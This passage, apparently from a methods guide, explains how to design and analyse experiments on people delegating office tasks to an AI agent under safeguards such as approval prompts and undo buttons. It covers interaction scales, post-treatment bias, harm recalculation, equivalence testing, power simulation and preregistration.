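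If participants can also choose "The agent prepares it and I finish it", the outcome has three ordered levels. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* used an ordered version of the regression for a similar scale, which estimates how much each factor shifts people towards fuller delegation.

### Converting the interaction into rates

β₃ can have the opposite sign from the difference between the percentage-point changes in delegation. Suppose the safeguard raises delegation of reversible tasks from 80% to 90% and of irreversible tasks from 30% to 45%. The increase is larger for irreversible tasks (15 percentage points against 10), but β₃ is −0.16. Moving from 80% to 90% is a large step in log-odds because the rate is already close to 100%.

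Grossmann (2025), in *The Problem with Interactions*, shows how much the choice of scale matters when testing for an interaction. If three of the four groups in an experiment have success rates of 60%, 30% and 80%, "no interaction" could mean a fourth rate of 50% if effects add up in rates, 40% if they multiply, or about 53% if they add up in log-odds. With enough participants, the same data would show an interaction in one model and none in another.

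Grossmann treats the right scale as an open question. For harm, however, there is a good reason to use rates, because each extra irreversible task delegated raises expected harm by the same amount, whether delegation goes from 30% to 40% or from 80% to 90%.

A larger rise in delegation for irreversible tasks does not show that people thought differently about them. If β₃ were zero, the safeguard would still raise delegation from 30% to 49% for irreversible tasks and from 80% to 90% for reversible ones. *Marginal effects for the stochastic actor-oriented model* (2026), which deals with models of social networks, calls this a "mechanical" interaction. The difference matters for harm, but it may exist only because the delegation rate for reversible tasks had less room to rise. The experimenter should therefore report β₃ alongside the rates.

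To get the rates, the experimenter should predict every participant's probability on every task with and without the safeguard, then average. Putting the coefficients directly into the formula gives the rate for a typical person on a typical task, which can differ substantially from the average. If people's log-odds vary with a standard deviation of 1.5, a rate of 90% for the typical person corresponds to an average of 83%.

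### Checking can be measured only on delegated tasks

Comparing how carefully the groups check is harder, because review time and detection can be measured only on tasks that people delegate. Suppose everyone spends 30 seconds checking a reversible task and 90 seconds checking an irreversible one, with or without a safeguard. People without the safeguard delegate eight reversible tasks and three irreversible ones, so their average check lasts 46 seconds. People with the safeguard delegate nine reversible tasks and six irreversible ones, so their average check lasts 54 seconds. The safeguard appears to make people check more carefully, but the averages differ only because the two groups delegate a different mix of tasks.

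Comparing only irreversible tasks doesn't solve the problem. The three irreversible tasks that people delegate without a safeguard may be the easiest to check, and the people who delegate them may be unusually bold. Adding the number of delegated tasks to the regression doesn't help either, because the safeguard influences that number. *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment* (Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres, 2018) shows that this kind of adjustment can bias a result by any amount in either direction. Of the 75 political science articles it examined that reported experiments, 35 either adjusted for something measured after treatment or dropped cases because of it.

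Medical researchers face the same difficulty when patients die before their outcome can be measured. *Outcomes truncated by death in RCTs* (2023) simulated trials in which the treatment affected survival but had no effect on the outcome being studied. Comparing only the survivors could make the treatment appear to improve or worsen that outcome.

*Avoiding Post-Treatment Bias in Audit Experiments* (Coppock, 2018) gives a closer parallel. It reanalyses an experiment in which American election officials received emails from senders with Latino or non-Latino white names. The officials answered 64.8% of the emails from senders with Latino names and 70.5% of the rest. The original researchers also wanted to know whether the replies were equally friendly, but an unanswered email has no reply to rate. Likewise, if a participant would delegate a task only with an undo button, there is no review time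 to measure without the button. The button's effect on review time is defined only for tasks that the participant would delegate either way, and the experimenter cannot tell which tasks those are.

Coppock tried several ways of handling unanswered emails. Among the replies officials sent, those to Latino names were 3.5 percentage points less likely to be friendly, a difference that could be due to chance. When he counted unanswered emails as not friendly, the gap was 6.1 points and statistically significant. When he calculated limits on the effect for officials who would have answered either sender, he could say only that it was between −66 and +65 points.

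The office experiment can do better because the experimenter controls the tasks. The four assigned tasks give every group the same work to check and each person one chance to detect an error. With 175 people per group and about 60% of errors detected, the experiment has an 80% chance of picking up a fall of roughly 15 percentage points in the detection rate. Picking up a smaller fall would require more people or more assigned tasks. Announcing undo to some participants only after they have chosen their tasks also keeps the groups comparable.

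Another remedy is to use an outcome defined for every task, such as whether the participant delegated the task and accepted the result without opening it. If participants do this for 3 of the 20 tasks without a safeguard and for 6 with one, the rate doubles from 15% to 30%. Harm from the agent's errors is also defined for every task, since it is zero for tasks the participant keeps. These outcomes allow a fair comparison of the groups, but they combine delegation with checking, so they cannot show which of the two changed.

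### Recalculating harm under another safeguard

The second row of the worked example, in which people have the prompt but behave as if they did not, describes a group that doesn't exist. The experimenter has to calculate it by taking the recorded choices of one group and applying another safeguard to them:

| | Choices made without the safeguard (8 and 3) | Choices made with the safeguard (9 and 6) |
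|---|---|---|
| 50% of errors stopped | 1.90 | 3.45 |
| 80% of errors stopped | 0.76 | 1.38 |

A company that knows only how its current users behave can calculate only the right-hand column. It would conclude that the safeguard reduces harm by 60%, from 3.45 to 1.38. But people without the safeguard would have delegated less, so the real reduction is 27%, from 1.90 to 1.38.

This calculation is easiest for an automatic blocker. The software replays each control participant's session, removes the errors that the blocker would have caught, and adds up the losses from the rest. It can also replay the sessions with errors in different places, so that the result depends less on where the errors happened to fall.

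The replay assumes that people would have checked in the same way under the other safeguard. This is the right assumption for separating the effect of delegation, but a poor prediction of what people would do, since they may check less once they feel protected. It is even harder to defend for an approval prompt, because the experimenter must also guess how control participants would have answered the prompt. The assigned tasks provide the best available estimate of those answers.

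The experimenter can also calculate how wrong the assumption would have to be to change the conclusion. If people delegate nine reversible and six irreversible tasks, harm is 6.9 × (1 − *s*), where *s* is the share of errors that people and software together stop. Harm reaches 1.90 when *s* is about 72%, so the prompt reduces harm as long as *s* stays above about 72%.

### When more delegation is worthwhile

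People use an agent to save time, so a rise in harm does not by itself mean that they delegated too much. Suppose each delegated task saves time worth 0.25 in the units of the example. Delegating a task is worthwhile if:

*e* × (1 − *s*) × *L* < value of the time saved

Without a safeguard, the expected loss on an irreversible task is 0.50, so people should delegate none of the ten. A prompt that stops 80% of errors lowers the expected loss to 0.20, so delegating all ten makes sense. An undo button leaves it at 0.50. An increase from three delegated irreversible tasks to six is therefore justified with the prompt but excessive with the undo button.

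*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) derives a similar rule: a user who knows how large an AI's errors are on each task should delegate only the tasks where those errors are below a threshold. Users who are less sure how large the errors are may sensibly require strong evidence that delegation is safe. A participant who keeps the customer email instead of delegating it, despite a good blocker, may just doubt that the blocker is reliable.

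People can be better off when harm goes up. In the last row of the worked example, harm rises from 1.90 without the prompt to 2.07 with it. But people delegate 15 tasks instead of 11, so the time saved minus the harm rises from 0.85 to 1.68.

If only 70% of errors are stopped, the expected loss on an irreversible task is 0.30, slightly more than the time is worth, so the best choice is to delegate only the ten reversible tasks, for a net gain of 2.20. People in the example fall 0.52 short of this. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, propose a way to divide such a shortfall into parts when people decide whether to follow an AI's advice. They calculate how well a rational person would do if she had to follow the AI as often as the real participants did but could choose the best occasions.

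In the office, a rational person who had to delegate 15 tasks would choose all ten reversible ones and five irreversible ones, for a gain of 1.95. Participants therefore lose 0.25 by delegating too many tasks and 0.27 by delegating the wrong ones. Guo and colleagues measure the loss in payoffs because people can rely far too much or too little and still lose almost nothing when both options are about equally good.

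The value of the time saved also depends on how the safeguard works. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, observed that when people find an agent's error, they locate its source, correct it and have the agent redo the later steps. The researchers' model schedules checks during a task by weighing the time each check takes against the time it saves on redoing work. In an experiment with 48 people, these checks cut completion time by 13.5% compared with checking only at the end. A safeguard like this can make delegation worthwhile even if it prevents no losses.

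#### Worthwhile for whom

An employee may gain from delegation that harms her employer. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, analyse this case with a model in which a worker decides whether to delegate and how much effort to put into checking. If she detects an error, she redoes the task. When she delegates, the probability of success is:

success = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *f* × *w*

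Here *a* is the AI's success rate, *w* is the worker's own success rate and *f* is the share of AI errors she detects. With Huang and colleagues' illustrative values (*a* = 0.65 and *w* = 0.75), she must detect at least 38% of the errors for delegation to match her own success rate.

The worker may delegate even if she detects too few errors for the employer to benefit, because she saves effort and bears only part of the loss from failure. In the model, better checking ability can leave the employer worse off, because someone who used to work by hand may start delegating before she checks well enough for the employer to benefit. More reliable AI can have the same effect on people who check poorly. A safeguard that stops some errors could plausibly have it too.

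Huang and colleagues illustrate the model with one clinician's diagnoses in 38 cases. The clinician got everything right in 44.7% of cases when working alone and 39.5% when using AI, which reduced the time taken by about a third. The model implies that the clinician detected only 9% of the AI's errors. The difference in accuracy is just two cases, so the example shows how to apply the model but is not evidence that the model is correct.

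Researchers should therefore calculate the value of delegation in the office experiment twice, once with the participant's deductions and once with the losses a real company would suffer. If a wrong email costs the participant 10 and the company another 10, their combined expected loss under the prompt is 0.40. Delegation then leaves the participant better off but makes the two of them worse off in total.

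### Showing that an effect is too small to matter

Suppose a safeguard raises delegation of irreversible tasks by 2 percentage points and the difference is not statistically significant. This doesn't show that people did not compensate for the safeguard, because the experiment may have been too small to detect compensation. To support the conclusion that they did not, the experimenter needs an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out every effect large enough to matter.

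The usual method for showing that an effect is too small to matter, described in *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, is to choose the smallest effect that would matter and check whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between minus and plus that amount. In the chapter's example, the moods of two groups of 15 people differ by 0.32 points, and a difference of 0.5 would matter. The interval runs from −0.99 to 0.35, so the result is inconclusive. With 200 people per group and the same averages, the interval runs from −0.498 to −0.14, so the difference is statistically significant but too small to matter.

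For risk compensation, only an increase in delegation matters, so only the upper end of the interval needs to fall below the limit. The harm formula can supply that limit. Suppose the experimenter decides that compensation matters if it cancels a quarter of a safeguard's protection. The prompt prevents harm of 1.14, and each extra irreversible task adds 0.20, so the limit is 1.4 extra tasks out of ten, or 14 percentage points. The undo button prevents only 0.24, and each extra task adds 0.50, so the limit is 1.2 points. An increase of 4.8 points would cancel all of the button's protection.

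If delegation rates have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points and each group has 175 people, an estimated increase of 2 points has a 90% interval from −3.3 to 7.3. For the prompt, this rules out an effect that matters. For undo, the same numbers are compatible with losing all the protection and more. If the button truly has no effect on delegation, the number of people needed for an 80% chance of showing it is:

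people per group = 2 × 30² × (1.645 + 0.84)² ÷ limit²

This gives about 480 people per group for a limit of 4.8 points, and about 7,700 for a limit of 1.2. An experimenter with a normal budget may be able to show that undo does not backfire, but not that compensation is negligible.

Such a result applies only to delegation. To claim that there was no risk compensation at all, the experimenter also needs an equivalence test for how well people checked the assigned tasks.

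### Simulating the sample size

The sample-size formulas for comparing different people or the same people twice treat each delegation rate as a single score. They leave out differences between tasks, so the experimenter should check their answer by simulation. *Estimating power in (generalized) linear mixed models* provides code for this. For the office experiment, the steps are:

1. Use pilot data to estimate the delegation rates and how much they vary between people and between tasks.
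2. Invent a set of participants and tasks with that much variation, and give the safeguard the smallest effect that matters.
3. Let the computer draw every choice at random, then run the planned regression and convert the results into rates.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often the test detects the effect.

If the test succeeds in 800 of 1,000 runs, the experiment has about an 80% chance of success, give or take 2.5 percentage points. *The Trajectory of Truth*, a study of how repetition makes statements seem true, planned its sample in much the same way. The researchers took the variation between people and between statements from an earlier dataset and set the smallest effect of interest at a tenth of a point on their rating scale.

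Simulation can show that recruiting more people no longer makes the estimate more precise. If the safeguard's effect varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an experiment with 20 tasks has a standard error of at least 2.2 points (10 ÷ √20) no matter how many people take part, and getting below that requires writing more tasks.

The experimenter should also simulate a safeguard with no effect, to see how often the equivalence test would confirm that it has none. *Simulation-Based Power Analyses for the Smallest Effect Size of Interest* warns that an experiment planned around the smallest effect that matters can still end inconclusively. Pilot estimates of variation are rough, so it's worth repeating the simulations with higher and lower values.

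### Registering one primary outcome

The experiment can measure many outcomes, including delegation of each kind of task, review time, detection and harm. If the safeguard affected none of them and the experimenter tested five independent outcomes at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive would be 23% (1 − 0.95⁵). Before collecting data, the experimenter should publicly register one primary outcome, the delegation rate for irreversible tasks, and one main comparison, such as undo against no safeguard.

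The registration should also specify the regression, the conversion into rates, the smallest effect that matters, the sample size and the rules for excluding people. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju registered five hypotheses, with a main model for each and alternative models to check whether the result depended on the method.

Harm is better as a secondary outcome, although it is what a company or user ultimately cares about, because it depends on losses and an error rate that the experimenter chose. A few errors with large losses can also account for most of the total. The registration should state the chosen values and the formula, so that nobody can adjust them after seeing the results. Readers who think a wrong email should count as a loss of 50 rather than 10 can then recalculate harm with their own figure.
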